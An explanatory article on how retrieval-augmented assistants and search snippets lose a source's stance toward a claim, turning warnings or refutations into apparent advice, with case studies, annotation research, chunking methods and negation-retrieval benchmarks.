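# How retrieval-augmented assistants confuse what a source endorses with what it only reports

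## What is the difference between endorsing a claim and reporting it?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages from a collection of documents or from the web, and a language model uses them to answer a question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG as the default way to give a model knowledge that it did not pick up in training, such as a client's files or yesterday's news.

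A text's *attitude* to a claim is how the author treats it, for example by asserting, quoting, doubting, refuting, forbidding, joking about or withdrawing it. An *endorsed claim* is one that the author puts forward as true, or an action that the author recommends. A *reported claim* appears in the text without the author vouching for it. *Attitude loss* is the error of repeating a claim but dropping or reversing the source's attitude to it. For example, an assistant may present a source's warning as advice.

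### One claim in seven frames

Take an invented claim, that garlic drops cure ear infections. A web page might contain it in any of these forms.

| Frame | Wording on the page | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted | "Garlic drops cure ear infections." | The author vouches for the claim. Whether it is true depends on how much the author knows about ears. |
| Quoted | "My neighbour says garlic drops cure ear infections." | The neighbour vouches for it. The author takes no position. |
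| Hedged | "Garlic drops may cure some ear infections." | The author thinks a cure possible and stops short of promising one. |
| Refuted | "It is a myth that garlic drops cure ear infections." | The author thinks the claim false, and thinks that some people believe it. |
| Under "do not" | Heading: "Do not do any of these at home." Item: "Put garlic drops in the ear to cure an infection." | The author advises against the drops, perhaps because they fail, perhaps because they do harm. |
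| Joke | "Garlic drops cure ear infections, and no vampire will ever whisper to you again." | Nothing about ear infections. |
| Withdrawn | "I wrote last year that garlic drops cure ear infections. I take that back." | The author once vouched for the claim and has stopped. The author may or may not now think it false. |

Quotations are the hardest of these to interpret, because readers may take a quoted claim as true even though "says" doesn't strictly commit the writer to it. *Did It Happen?* (de Marneffe, Manning and Potts, 2012) points out that if the *New York Times* printed "United Widget said that its chairman resigned", readers would reliably conclude that the chairman had resigned, since the company knows who its chairman is and the newspaper chose to print the statement. In the study, ten people judged each of 642 news sentences on a seven-point scale from certainly true to certainly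 false that included "unknown". At least six of the ten chose the same label for 500 sentences, and all ten agreed on only 165. The researchers had deliberately included many uncertain sentences, so ordinary news would probably produce more agreement.

Shortening the United Widget sentence to "United Widget's chairman resigned" therefore loses little, but the same cut turns the neighbour's hearsay into medical advice. *FactAppeal* (2025), a project on how news articles back up their facts, covers part of the difference between reporting and endorsing in its instructions for human labellers. An article may only report someone's words, or it may use the speaker's authority as a reason to accept the claim. An author who writes "ear surgeons say it works, so try it" endorses the claim by relying on the surgeons' authority.

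### Using words, mentioning them and vouching for them

Philosophers have long distinguished using an expression from mentioning it. In examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005), "Jim went to Paris" uses the name to talk about a man, while "'Jim' has three letters" mentions it to talk about a word. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) apply this distinction to longer stretches of text in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*. Calling a vaccine dangerous differs from criticising someone who calls vaccines dangerous, though both sentences contain the same phrase. They also found that people who rebut a claim tend to repeat it. In 1,826 pairs of a harmful post and a reply opposing it, the longest run of words shared by both averaged 3.44 words.

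Punctuation is a poor guide to whether words are being used or mentioned. Writers can mark a mention with italics or leave it unmarked, speakers usually don't mark it, and Gligorić and colleagues note that quotation marks are often missing online. A sentence can also use and mention the same words at once, as when a newspaper puts half of a politician's sentence in quotation marks and makes it part of its own. Philosophers have not agreed on a sharp definition of the distinction. One of the research questions in *Speaking of Language* (2026) is how well language models draw it.

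The distinction between use and mention covers only some of the seven frames, though. The vampire joke and the hedge both use the words "garlic drops cure ear infections" in their normal sense, but neither has the full *force* of an assertion. The logician Gottlob Frege separated the content of a sentence from the act of asserting it as true. For example, someone who says "if it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" has not claimed that it is raining. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce made the same separation, writing that "one and the same proposition may be affirmed, denied, judged, doubted" without becoming a different proposition.

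The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* describes a family of theories in which asserting something means taking responsibility for its truth, so that others may blame the speaker if it proves false. This fits the garlic examples well. A speaker who hedges takes on less responsibility, and one who jokes takes on none. A speaker can also pass the burden of defending a claim to someone else whose word they rely on, or escape it by withdrawing the claim. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that no conventional sign could guarantee an assertion, because actors and jokers would use the sign too. If he is right, software cannot find every joke by looking for a mark in the sentence.

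Linguists have turned the same idea into something that people can label, which they call the author's *commitment*. Saurí and Pustejovsky (2012), in *Are You Sure That This Happened?*, grade it along two lines, positive or negative and certain, probable or possible, with a further value for no commitment. Every event in a text has the text's author as its default source, and verbs bring in others. Small changes of wording matter a great deal here:

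- "My neighbour *knows* that garlic drops cure ear infections" commits both the neighbour and the author to the claim.
- With *says*, the neighbour is committed and the author is not.
- With *denies*, the neighbour rejects the claim and the author still takes no position.
- With *pretends*, the neighbour presents the claim as true and the author presents it as false.

Sources in news stories often mention events without committing to them as fact. FactBank is a collection of 208 news documents that Saurí and Pustejovsky labelled using this scheme. It has 13,460 labels, each giving one source's position on one event. De Marneffe and colleagues found that in 34.2 percent of them, the source does not know whether the event is a fact or does not commit to it. That figure includes hopes and offers as well as quotations.

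### Who, with what attitude, and what

A claim in a text has three parts: a holder, the holder's attitude, and the content that attitude is about. If the author asserts that garlic drops cure ear infections, the parts are (author, asserts, garlic drops cure ear infections). If the author refutes the claim, only the attitude changes, from "asserts" to "rejects". If the author quotes a neighbour who makes the claim, it needs two entries, one in which the neighbour asserts it and one in which the author takes no position on it.

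Researchers have used similar notations for years. *Assessing Partisan Traits of News Text Attributions* (2019) builds on PARC3, a format that labels the source, the cue (such as "said" or "argued") and the content of attributions in news text. In *Zero-Shot Belief*, Murzaku and Rambow (2025) describe the task as "who has what belief towards what". In their example, "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers", the author vouches that the company said this, but only the company vouches that it is phasing out the routers. Saurí and Pustejovsky analyse a sentence with more layers, "Nelles said that Germany has been pretending for long that nuclear power is safe". Here Germany holds that nuclear power is safe, Nelles holds that it is not, and the writer takes no side.

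Each holder of a position needs a separate entry. The note format in *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), a study of how notes keep or lose a claim's standing, has only one slot each for claim, source and certainty. When a sales team names Helsinki as the responsible office and a planning document names Berlin, both have to share the source slot. Saurí and Pustejovsky's scheme also has a place for time, which is needed to record a withdrawal because the same author holds different positions on different dates.

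In this notation, attitude loss means that an answer keeps only the content. Users then fill the two empty places themselves, because, as de Marneffe and colleagues observe, a plain declarative sentence conveys firm commitment by whoever utters it. If the assistant writes "Garlic drops cure ear infections", the user reads it as the assistant's own assertion. Saurí and Pustejovsky warned of a similar error in 2012, using the sentence "Berlusconi said that Ruby was the niece of Egyptian President Hosni Mubarak". A system that cannot tie the claim to Berlusconi will treat it as a fact about the world. The plain sentence happens to preserve the attitude when the page's author did assert the claim, but it gets the attitude wrong in the six other garlic frames.

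An assistant can also make the opposite error and add a doubt that the author never expressed, for example by rewriting the firm assertion that garlic drops help as "some people believe that garlic drops help".

### Where the parts go missing in a RAG system

Suppose a clinic publishes a page headed "Do not do any of these at home", with garlic drops near the bottom of a long list. A user asks an assistant whether garlic drops cure ear infections.

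Before a question arrives, the system cuts the page into *chunks*, short pieces that it can index and fetch separately. The simplest method cuts after a fixed number of tokens (words or parts of words), which, as Tang and colleagues put it, severs content "mid-thought". *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares chunks of 80, 100, 120 and 140 tokens, without overlap, and discards any with fewer than 20. With a long list, the heading and the garlic item would land in different chunks, and a short last line such as "None of these works" could be discarded. The experiment checks whether the correct answer survives the cutting, but an answer can survive while the heading that tells readers how to take it is in another chunk.

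Cutting a document into chunks is more likely to lose the holder and the attitude than the content, because authors often put those two outside the sentence that contains the claim, in a heading or in a name three paragraphs earlier. A search snippet about seizures lost its "do not" in much the same way. Anthropic, the AI company, gives the example of a chunk that reads "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter", which doesn't identify the company or the quarter. It recommends adding a short explanation of the context to the start of each chunk. *Web Retrieval-Aware Chunking (W-RAC) for Efficient and Cost-Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) instead has rules that repeat a parent heading in the chunk for every section beneath it and keep the steps of a procedure together. Either method could keep the clinic's "do not" with the garlic drops, provided that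 the software recognises the heading as a heading.

The system next turns each chunk into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts on similar subjects have similar embeddings. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* uses a model that produces 384 numbers per chunk. Conventional systems compute these numbers from the chunk alone, so a heading in another chunk doesn't affect them. Tang and colleagues describe an alternative, late chunking, which runs the whole document through the model first and divides it afterwards.

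The system also embeds the user's question and fetches the chunks whose embeddings are closest to it, often combining this with a search for exact words. A page that recommends garlic drops and a page that warns against them share a subject and much of their vocabulary. At this stage, the system can fetch the chunk that contains the claim but miss the chunk that corrects it.

A second model may then *rerank* the fetched chunks by relevance, and other software may shorten them. Tang and colleagues survey methods for doing this, including one that keeps the sentences that help the model answer and another that replaces passages with summaries. The sentence "I heard this from my neighbour" adds little to an answer about ears, so the shortening software could well remove it.

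The system pastes the remaining text into the prompt, and the language model writes the answer. Even when the prompt includes who holds a claim and their attitude toward it, the model may leave both out, and sometimes the instructions nearly require it to. *RAG-Stress* (2026), a test of how far models rely on the documents they receive, uses a prompt that asks for "only the answer phrase or entity", without reasoning or citations, which leaves little room for anything but the claim's content.

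The last step is the *citation*, a link from a sentence in the answer to the document behind it. The pipeline in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) prompts the model to give citations for each claim. It also stores headings and authorship from the start, which helps to identify the page's author, but not a neighbour whom the author quotes. If the answer reads "Garlic drops cure ear infections" and links to the clinic, the link correctly records where the words came from, but it also makes the mistake look better founded, at least to a user who does not click.

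Newer "agentic" systems repeat these stages, with the model deciding what to search for and when to stop. If a claim loses the context that shows whether its source endorses it or only reports it, the claim can still influence the next search.

### Invented claims and mistaken sources

Attitude loss is easy to confuse with invention, where a model writes something no source contains. Retrieval reduces invention but doesn't end it, according to *REMORA* (2026), a paper on a voice-operated memory assistant. In attitude loss, the source does contain the words. Fetching more pages may not help, since the system already had the right one, and a reader who skims that page for the sentence will find it and may miss the error.

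*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) defines terms that cover both errors. A claim in an answer is supported if the retrieved passages contain enough evidence to entail it, and refuted if they contain enough to contradict it. It is ungrounded if the passages do not support it, even though it may be true. A flat statement about garlic drops is therefore refuted when it comes from the page about myths, and ungrounded when it comes from the page about the neighbour, because a neighbour's opinion entails nothing about ears. A *support check*, in which a person or a model tests whether a cited document backs a sentence, would catch both errors if it followed these definitions, but would miss them if it looked only for matching words.

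An assistant can report a source accurately even when the source is mistaken. If a herbalist writes that garlic drops cure ear infections and the assistant reports that the herbalist recommends them, the assistant has preserved the holder, the attitude and the content, but the herbalist is wrong. Fixing that error takes a better source or a model that is allowed to disagree with its source. *RAG-Stress* tests prompts with and without this permission. Its strict prompt tells the model to answer from the documents "even if the documents appear mistaken", while its soft prompt lets the model prefer its own knowledge when the documents conflict with well-known facts. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) allows for both mistaken sources and misreporting when it notes that retrieval does not guarantee that the material is correct or that the model uses it appropriately.

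Attitude loss can occur whether or not the claim is true. If a page wrongly dismisses a sound remedy as a myth, and an assistant cites that page as recommending it, the user gets good advice but a false account of what the page says.

### Two meanings of "attribution"

The literature uses "attribution" for two things that an answer can do separately. In journalism research, it concerns whose information a sentence contains. *Identifying Informational Sources in News Articles* (2023) counts a sentence as attributable to a source if there is an explicit or implicit indication that its facts came from that source. In research on AI answers, it usually concerns links to documents. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of systems that generate text from evidence, classifies them by attribution approach and citation style, and *REMORA* describes attribution work as requiring citations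 and testing whether they support the text.

*Speaker attribution* is the clearer name for saying whose claim it is, as in "the author's neighbour says that garlic drops cure ear infections", which names the speaker but doesn't cite the page. In papers on AI answers, a score for "attribution" normally measures the links instead. An assistant could therefore score well by writing "Garlic drops cure ear infections" with a link to the page, without mentioning the neighbour.

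## How did search snippets turn warnings into advice?

A *featured snippet* is a box at the top of Google's results that answers a search with a passage copied from a web page. Google was showing these boxes long before May 2024, when it released AI Overviews in the United States. AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes from several pages. A featured snippet, by contrast, contains only words from the page, so if it reverses the author's advice, the software must have left something out. RAG systems run the same risk when they divide pages into chunks, before a language model has seen any of the text.

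### The seizure snippet

In October 2021, people who searched Google for "had a seizure, now what?" saw a list taken from a University of Utah Health web page. It began "Hold the person down or try to stop their movements." The other items were putting something in the person's mouth, giving CPR or mouth-to-mouth breathing during the seizure, and giving food or water before the person was alert again. The hospital had listed all four as things *not* to do. PhoneArena's *10-year old girl might have died had she followed Alexa's recommendation* (2021) prints both versions, which differ in substance only by the words "do not". A Twitter user had posted both on 16 October, and the technology news site The Verge confirmed the result. By late December, Google no longer showed it.

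The snippet kept one piece of the warning. The item about the mouth still ended with a bracketed note about injuries to the teeth or jaw, because the hospital had put that note in the item itself. Google was therefore recommending an action while naming the injuries it could cause.

In August 2022, Google announced two improvements to featured snippets. One checks whether a snippet's *callout*, the few words in large type above the passage, agrees with other web pages that Google considers high-quality. This was meant for errors like one in which Google, asked how long sunlight takes to reach the Earth, highlighted the distance from Pluto. The other is meant to recognise questions with a false premise, such as "when did Snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln", for which Google had shown the real date of Lincoln's death. Google said it now showed 40 percent fewer featured snippets for such questions.

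In *Google search will stop telling you when Snoopy assassinated Abe Lincoln*, Robertson reported for The Verge that Pandu Nayak, Google's vice-president for search, had acknowledged that neither system would help with the seizure snippet. Nayak said that preventing such errors depends on making sure Google's algorithms "appropriately extract enough of the context".

The two systems would miss it because someone who asks what to do after a seizure hasn't assumed anything false, and the hospital is a reliable source whose advice agrees with that of other reliable sources. A consensus check that compared only wording might even approve the snippet, because other first-aid pages also mention holding the person down, in order to forbid it. *First Aid for Seizures*, from the CDC, the US public health agency, includes the line "Don't hold the person down".

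### Risotto, onions and ticks

Nozzle, a company that tracks search rankings, described a less dangerous case. For the search "How to make the best risotto", Google showed a numbered list from an article in the food magazine Bon Appétit about the eight most common mistakes in cooking risotto. The magazine had explained this in the subtitle and crossed out every item on the list. Google's snippet left out the subtitle and the crossing-out, and the list was laid out like the steps of a recipe.

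In 2012, the journalist Tom Scocca timed how long onions take to caramelise and reported in Slate that they needed 28 minutes at the highest heat with constant stirring, or 45 minutes at a sensible pace. The article quoted and disputed a *New York Times* recipe that gave the time as about ten minutes. In March 2017, Scocca searched Google for the answer and got "about 5 minutes". He wrote in *Google's Algorithm Is Lying to You About Onions*, published by Gizmodo, that Google had copied the recipe's words from the Slate article and credited them to that article. The snippet also misstated the recipe's time by leaving out a second five-minute stage.

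After Scocca complained in public, Google replaced the passage with a correct one from the same article. Quartz asked Google for a comment and did not immediately get one.

A careful person reading any of the three pages would have seen that the source rejected what the snippet presented as advice. The hospital wrote "do not", the magazine crossed out its list, and Scocca set the recipe apart as a quotation and then argued against it. None of the sources was wrong, so a filter for unreliable websites would not have caught any of these errors.

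Some snippets correctly show what a source recommends but omit an important detail. In 2022, Gizmodo Australia searched for "can I remove a tick with my teeth?" and got the CDC's advice to "pull upward with steady, even pressure". The CDC does recommend pulling upward, but with tweezers, which the snippet left out. This is as misleading to a reader as the seizure snippet, but it needs a different test, because checking whether the author endorses the sentence would catch only the seizure error.

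### How the software leaves the warning behind

Google has not published exactly how it picks snippets. According to an older version of its help page, Google shows them when "specific passages found on relevant webpages" can answer the question. The current version adds only that Google picks them by how well they answer the question and how helpful they are. The steps below are therefore a reconstruction from these statements and the errors themselves.

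The software extracts the text from the page's code, but human readers also rely heavily on formatting and pictures. Strikethrough and red type are instructions to the browser about how to draw a sentence. If the software discards those instructions, a crossed-out mistake looks the same as a recommended step. An indented quotation can lose its indent and merge with the author's own sentences, and two columns headed "Do" and "Don't" may end up as one list. Pictures are lost too, unless someone has described them in the code. The text of the CDC page includes the words "Don't sign" just above its list of things to avoid. These words appear to describe an icon, so they preserve its meaning even if the picture is lost.

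Next, the software looks for a short passage that matches the search. Birkun and Gautam (2023), in *Dr. Google's Advice on First Aid*, suggest that Google's system quotes the passage that most closely resembles the question and cannot analyse the page as a whole. A heading such as "Do not" adds little to the match because it doesn't mention seizures, while the items below it contain all the relevant words.

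According to Nozzle, Google tends to show numbered lists when a search seems to ask for the steps of a task, as "How to make the best risotto" does. "Had a seizure, now what?" is close to such a search. A list of mistakes or prohibitions looks just like a list of steps. An English prohibition is "do not" followed by the plain form of the verb, so if the writer puts "do not" in a heading to avoid repeating it, each item below becomes a grammatical instruction to do the forbidden thing.

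Finally, Google displays the passage in large type above the other results. Birkun and Gautam note that Google sometimes reads snippets aloud in voice search. A listener cannot see whether the list is crossed out on the page.

### A list cut in two

The same thing can happen in a RAG system without any search for the best quotation. Take a short version of the clinic's page about ears:

> **Do not do any of these at home**
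>
> 1. Clean inside the ear with a cotton bud.
> 2. Hold a lit candle to the ear to draw out wax.
> 3. Pour warm oil into the ear to stop pain.
> 4. Put garlic drops in the ear to cure an infection.
> 5. Stop taking antibiotics as soon as the pain goes.

Suppose the system cuts the text after every 36 words. Real chunks are usually longer, but so are many real lists. The heading has 8 words and the first three items have 8, 11 and 9, for a total of 36. The first chunk contains the heading and items 1 to 3, and the second contains items 4 and 5.

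A user asks, "Do garlic drops cure ear infections?" The second chunk contains "garlic drops", "cure" and "infection". The first chunk has none of these words, although it is about ears. If the system fetches only the best match, the language model receives the question and this text:

> 4. Put garlic drops in the ear to cure an infection. 5. Stop taking antibiotics as soon as the pain goes.

A model that answers "Yes, the clinic recommends garlic drops" has read the snippet correctly, because nothing in it shows that the clinic was warning against both the drops and the advice about antibiotics. The number 4 hints that something came before, and a model with medical knowledge may flag the antibiotics advice as suspicious. Instructing the model to stick to its sources would make the error more likely, since only its own knowledge could still prevent it.

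Many systems overlap neighbouring chunks so that a sentence at the boundary appears in both. A nine-word overlap would only add a third piece of bad advice, the warm oil, to the start of the second chunk. The second chunk would include the heading only if the overlap covered the whole first chunk.

Fetching more chunks may help, because the model might then receive the heading as well as the list that includes garlic drops. But the heading might come after the list, or a passage from another website might separate them. The model would then have to work out that the heading in one passage applies to the list in another.

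### How often does this happen?

The seizure, risotto and onion cases show that the error occurs, but not how often. People noticed them because they were shocking or funny, and because someone clicked through to the page. No one knows how many other reversed warnings went unnoticed, or how many millions of snippets were fine. Google's 40 percent reduction doesn't establish a rate either, because it applies to questions with false premises, which Google called "not very common" without giving a number.

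Two studies have measured the quality of snippets on health questions. In December 2022 and January 2023, Birkun and Gautam made ten searches about bleeding, chest pain, choking, seizures and a person who is not breathing. They collected featured snippets and the answers under "People also ask", a box of related questions that Google answers in the same format. Of the 98 items, 27 were relevant, non-duplicate answers about first aid for adults. They checked both these answers and their source pages against the Red Cross guidelines.

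The source articles gave much more complete first-aid advice than the snippets. Only 3 of the 27 snippets included advice to call an ambulance, while 22 of the source articles gave an emergency number. On average, each first-aid instruction for seizures appeared in full in 19.5 percent of snippets, the highest average for any emergency. The averages for the source articles ranged from 16.7 percent for chest pain to 47.6 percent for bleeding. Cutting a passage out of a page therefore loses much of what the page's author thought important.

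However, the study doesn't include a count of how many warnings became advice. Two-thirds of the snippets contained instructions that went against the guidelines or were unsuitable for untrained people, but some of the source pages contained such instructions too. For example, rolling the person onto their side during a seizure counted as harmful in the study, but University of Utah Health's current page, *How to Recognize the Signs of an Epileptic Seizure*, recommends it for seizures with jerking movements. A snippet that repeated this recommendation would count as harmful even though it would accurately reflect the hospital's advice.

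In the larger study, *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) ran 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy through Google on 8 and 9 April 2025. Most were real searches, and the rest were rewordings such as "is it safe" and "is it unsafe". An AI Overview appeared for 84 percent of the questions and a featured snippet for about a third. For the 322 questions where both appeared, human annotators judged whether the two agreed.

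| Type of disagreement | Full text of both boxes | Highlighted text only |
|---|---|---|
| Direct opposites, such as safe and unsafe | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Different numbers, such as ages or durations | 18.7% | 23.2% |
| Other mismatches, such as different conditions or degrees of certainty | 11.8% | 14.9% |
| Total | 32.3% | 40.7% |

The two boxes disagree in a third of cases, mostly about numbers. A reversed warning would normally appear as a direct contradiction between the boxes, which occurred in about six of the 322 pairs (1.8 percent). All of these came from yes-or-no questions, where the rate was 11.1 percent. In one example, the boxes gave pregnant women conflicting advice about feta cheese, which can carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause miscarriage.

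Even these six pairs may not include a reversed warning. Hu and colleagues compared the boxes with each other, not with the pages behind them. If one website permits feta and another forbids it, two faithful boxes will contradict each other. The comparison can also miss errors, because two boxes that drop the same "do not" will match. A lost "may" or "only if your doctor approves" would fall under the third row of the table, but that row also contains boxes that answer different parts of the question.

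The right-hand column shows the effect of cutting text more clearly. Google highlights part of the text in most boxes, and the disagreements rise from 32.3 to 40.7 percent if a reader looks only at the highlighted parts. The text around the highlights must therefore contain some of the conditions that reconcile two answers. Hu and colleagues also found that 89 percent of AI Overviews and 93 percent of featured snippets contained no advice to consult a health professional. They did not check how many of the source pages contained such advice.

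The reported errors from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern AI Overviews, and their causes are harder to establish. Futurism's *Dangerous Advice* (2026) describes a Guardian investigation that found an AI Overview advising people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, the opposite of what doctors recommend. This resembles the seizure snippet but may not be the same error. The model might have reversed a page's warning, copied a page that was wrong, or applied advice meant for other patients.

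Telling these apart requires capturing the answer and the pages behind it at the same moment, which is difficult with AI Overviews. According to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026), a cancer charity repeated exactly the same search and got a different summary drawn from different sources. Google told The Guardian that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets. That comparison is hard to interpret without a published error rate for featured snippets. The seizure and onion cases remain better evidence of reversal because people compared the answer with the page in both. A later section covers audits of assistants on news and trending searches, which do more of this checking.

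### Keeping the warning attached

Authors can protect their warnings by including the prohibition in each list item. The current University of Utah Health page has the item "Do not put anything in the person's mouth" in the middle of a list of things to do, and the CDC repeats "Don't" in the item although its heading already covers it. The prohibition then stays with the action even if the software extracts the item without its heading. This adds only a word or two per item, but it only works on pages whose authors think of it.

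Website owners can also keep a passage out of Google's snippets. Google's *Featured snippets and your website* describes how to do this by adding the *data-nosnippet* attribute to a page's code. A hospital could add it to a list of prohibitions, but snippets would then omit the warnings too. The attribute also applies to Google's snippets, not to every assistant that reads the web.

Users can report a snippet through a feedback link, and Google removes it if it breaks the rules, which cover medical content and claims that contradict expert consensus. This works only if a user suspects that something is wrong. For first aid, Birkun and Gautam propose the stricter solution of working with trusted organisations instead of generating answers automatically from assorted websites.

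Engineers have developed four ways to keep context with a chunk in RAG systems. Some change the text that the language model receives, while others change only the embedding that the system uses to find the chunk. This difference matters more for warnings than for most other text. The table applies each method to the garlic drops.

| Method | What the language model might receive |
|---|---|
| Plain chunks | "Put garlic drops in the ear to cure an infection." |
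| Repeating the heading | "Do not do any of these at home: Put garlic drops in the ear to cure an infection." |
| Adding a generated description, if it goes well | "From a clinic's list of things to avoid. Put garlic drops in the ear to cure an infection." |
| Adding a generated description, if it goes badly | "From a clinic's page on ear care at home. Put garlic drops in the ear to cure an infection." |
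| Embedding the whole document before cutting | "Put garlic drops in the ear to cure an infection." |
| Rewriting as a standalone statement, if it goes well | "The clinic advises against putting garlic drops in the ear." |
| Rewriting as a standalone statement, if it goes badly | "Garlic drops in the ear cure an infection." |

Repeating the heading is the simplest method and copies the clinic's own words. It fails when the warning is not in a heading, as with crossed-out items, or when the page's code marks the heading only as bold text.

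In Anthropic's method, *Contextual Retrieval*, a language model reads the whole document and one chunk, then writes a description of 50 to 100 tokens. The system includes this description when it computes the embedding. *Reconstructing Context* (2025) also uses the description in a keyword search.

*CRAwLeR* (2026), a paper on searching legal texts, summarises Anthropic's results on computer code, fiction and scientific papers. Anthropic measured how often a search's top 20 results missed the right material. The descriptions cut these failures by 35 percent. Adding a keyword search increased the reduction to 49 percent, and reranking the results increased it to 67 percent. However, *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) points out that the 35 and 49 percent figures come from Anthropic's internal benchmark, and that an independent evaluation found only marginal gains. It also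 cites evidence that added context helps when a system searches a whole collection but hurts when it looks for a passage within a single document.

A description can make a chunk easier to find but obscure the warning in it. "From a clinic's page on ear care at home" would help a system find the chunk about garlic drops, but it would also make the drops look like the clinic's advice. Developers could instruct the model that writes the descriptions to say whether the author recommends, forbids or merely quotes what is in the chunk. The system would then have to pass the description to the answering model as well as using it for search.

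Embedding the whole document before splitting it, or *late chunking*, has a more basic limitation because it doesn't change the text the answering model receives. The embedding for the garlic drops can reflect the heading if the document fits within the embedding model's limit, which is 8,192 tokens in one common version, but the text of the chunk still lacks "do not". Late chunking could help if it made the system choose a different passage.

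Its effect on search is also mixed. *Chunking Strategies for Multimodal AI Systems* (2025) lists improvements of 1.9, 1.34 and 6.52 percent on three collections of scientific and medical texts, measured by nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant results are nearer the top of the first ten. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* cites a 21-point fall on the same measure for another collection, CovidQA.

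Rewriting means turning a document into short statements that each make sense alone, often called *propositions*. This should suit warnings well, because the rewriter can include the author and the prohibition in every statement. But *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026) found that propositions did poorly in searches when the system embedded each one separately, and attributes this to the loss of the surrounding document. Performance improved when the embeddings included information from the surrounding text. Rewriting is also the riskiest of the four methods for preserving attitude. If the rewriter drops "do not" while preparing the collection, every later answer that uses the statement will rely on a false claim, and the system will no longer have the clinic's original wording to check it against.

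The scores behind these gains measure only whether a search finds the right passage, and they would be the same if the passage arrived without its "do not". They are therefore weak evidence that any of the methods prevents attitude loss, though repeating the heading clearly would in the clinic's case. Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty by collecting pages with lists of prohibitions, common mistakes and refuted quotations, processing them with each method, and counting how many items reach the language model with the author's attitude still attached. They would need to include pages that rely on crossing-out and colour, because a method that only moves headings would leave those unchanged.

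## Can a retrieval system tell a page that supports a claim from one that rejects it?

A system that compares embeddings mostly can't tell them apart, because its scores depend far more on a page's subject than on the author's view of it. Slower models that process the question and the page together do better, though they still make many mistakes. How much this affects the final answer depends partly on the question. If someone asks whether garlic drops cure ear infections, a page that calls the cure a myth may be the best one to find.

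### Why opposite claims get similar embeddings

Developers usually train an embedding model by giving it a question, a passage that answers it, and other passages that don't. Training moves the question's embedding towards the right passage and away from the others. The wrong passages are usually about different subjects, so the model can do well by matching subjects alone. Training rarely requires it to distinguish a passage that recommends garlic drops from one that warns against them.

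Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) give a related explanation in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*. Embedding models learn what words mean from the words around them, and a claim and its denial tend to appear among the same words.

The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings, *a* and *b*, is their cosine similarity:

> cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top half of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom half multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

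Suppose that an embedding had only three numbers, for garlic, for ear infections, and for accepting (+) or rejecting (−) the cure.

| Text | Embedding | Cosine with the question |
|---|---|---|
| "Do garlic drops cure ear infections?" | (4, 3, 0) | |
| "Garlic drops cure ear infections." | (4, 3, 1) | 25 / (5 × 5.10) = 0.98 |
| "It is a myth that garlic drops cure ear infections." | (4, 3, −1) | 25 / (5 × 5.10) = 0.98 |
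| A recipe for garlic bread | (4, 0, 0) | 16 / (5 × 4) = 0.80 |

The two statements about the cure get the same score, as they should, because the question is neutral. But if the user types the claim itself, "Garlic drops cure ear infections", the myth page still scores 0.92 and the recipe 0.78. The embedding reflects the author's attitude, but the shared subject affects the score more. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and none of them is labeled "accepts the cure" or anything similar.

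Truong and colleagues used MPNet, a common embedding model, to measure how similar three sentences were to "Global warming is real". "Global warming is a hoax" scored 0.81, higher than "There is no doubt that global warming is real" at 0.78. A sentence about there not being enough evidence scored 0.72. They then *fine-tuned* the model (trained it further) on sentences that GPT-3.5 had negated or hedged. The hoax sentence fell to 0.39 and the evidence sentence to 0.58, while the "no doubt" sentence rose to 0.85.

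### Encoding separately or reading together

A *bi-encoder* is a model that makes one embedding for the question and another for the page. The system can compute embeddings for all its pages in advance, so each new question needs only one more embedding and many quick comparisons. The drawback is that the model has to compress each page before any question arrives.

A *cross-encoder* takes the question and one page as a single text and produces a score. It can therefore relate a "not" in the question to an "except" on the page, but it has to run again for every page, which is too slow for a large collection. Developers typically use embeddings to pick a few dozen candidates and a cross-encoder to rerank them. A *listwise reranker* is a language model that takes the question and several numbered passages and lists the numbers in order of relevance.

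*Late interaction* is a compromise in which the model stores an embedding for each word or part of a word, then matches each part of the question to the most similar part of the page.

### NevIR and its reproduction

In *NevIR*, Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme (2023) tested how well retrieval systems handle negation. They collected 2,556 pairs of passages that were nearly identical except for a negation. In one pair, both passages say that steel replaced nickel in coins, but the first adds "except in the United States and Canada", while the second extends the change to both countries. Paid workers wrote a question for each passage, such as which countries did not replace nickel and which did. The questions could not use any word that appeared in only one of the passages, so systems could not succeed by simple word matching.

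A system gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the right passage first for both questions. Random guessing would do this 25 percent of the time (½ × ½). A system that always prefers the same passage gets half of the individual questions right but scores zero on pairs. A score below 25 percent therefore usually means the negation made little difference to the ranking, rather than that the system interpreted it backwards.

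In *Reproducing NevIR* (2025), van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues repeated the test and added newer models.

| Type of system | Best paired score in 2023 | Best newly added model in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain keyword matching | 2.0% | none added |
| Keyword matching with learned weights | 8.7% | 9.9% |
| Bi-encoder | 11.1% | 39.0% |
| Late interaction | 19.7% | none added |
| Cross-encoder | 50.6% | 65.2% |
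| Listwise reranker | not tested | 77.3% |

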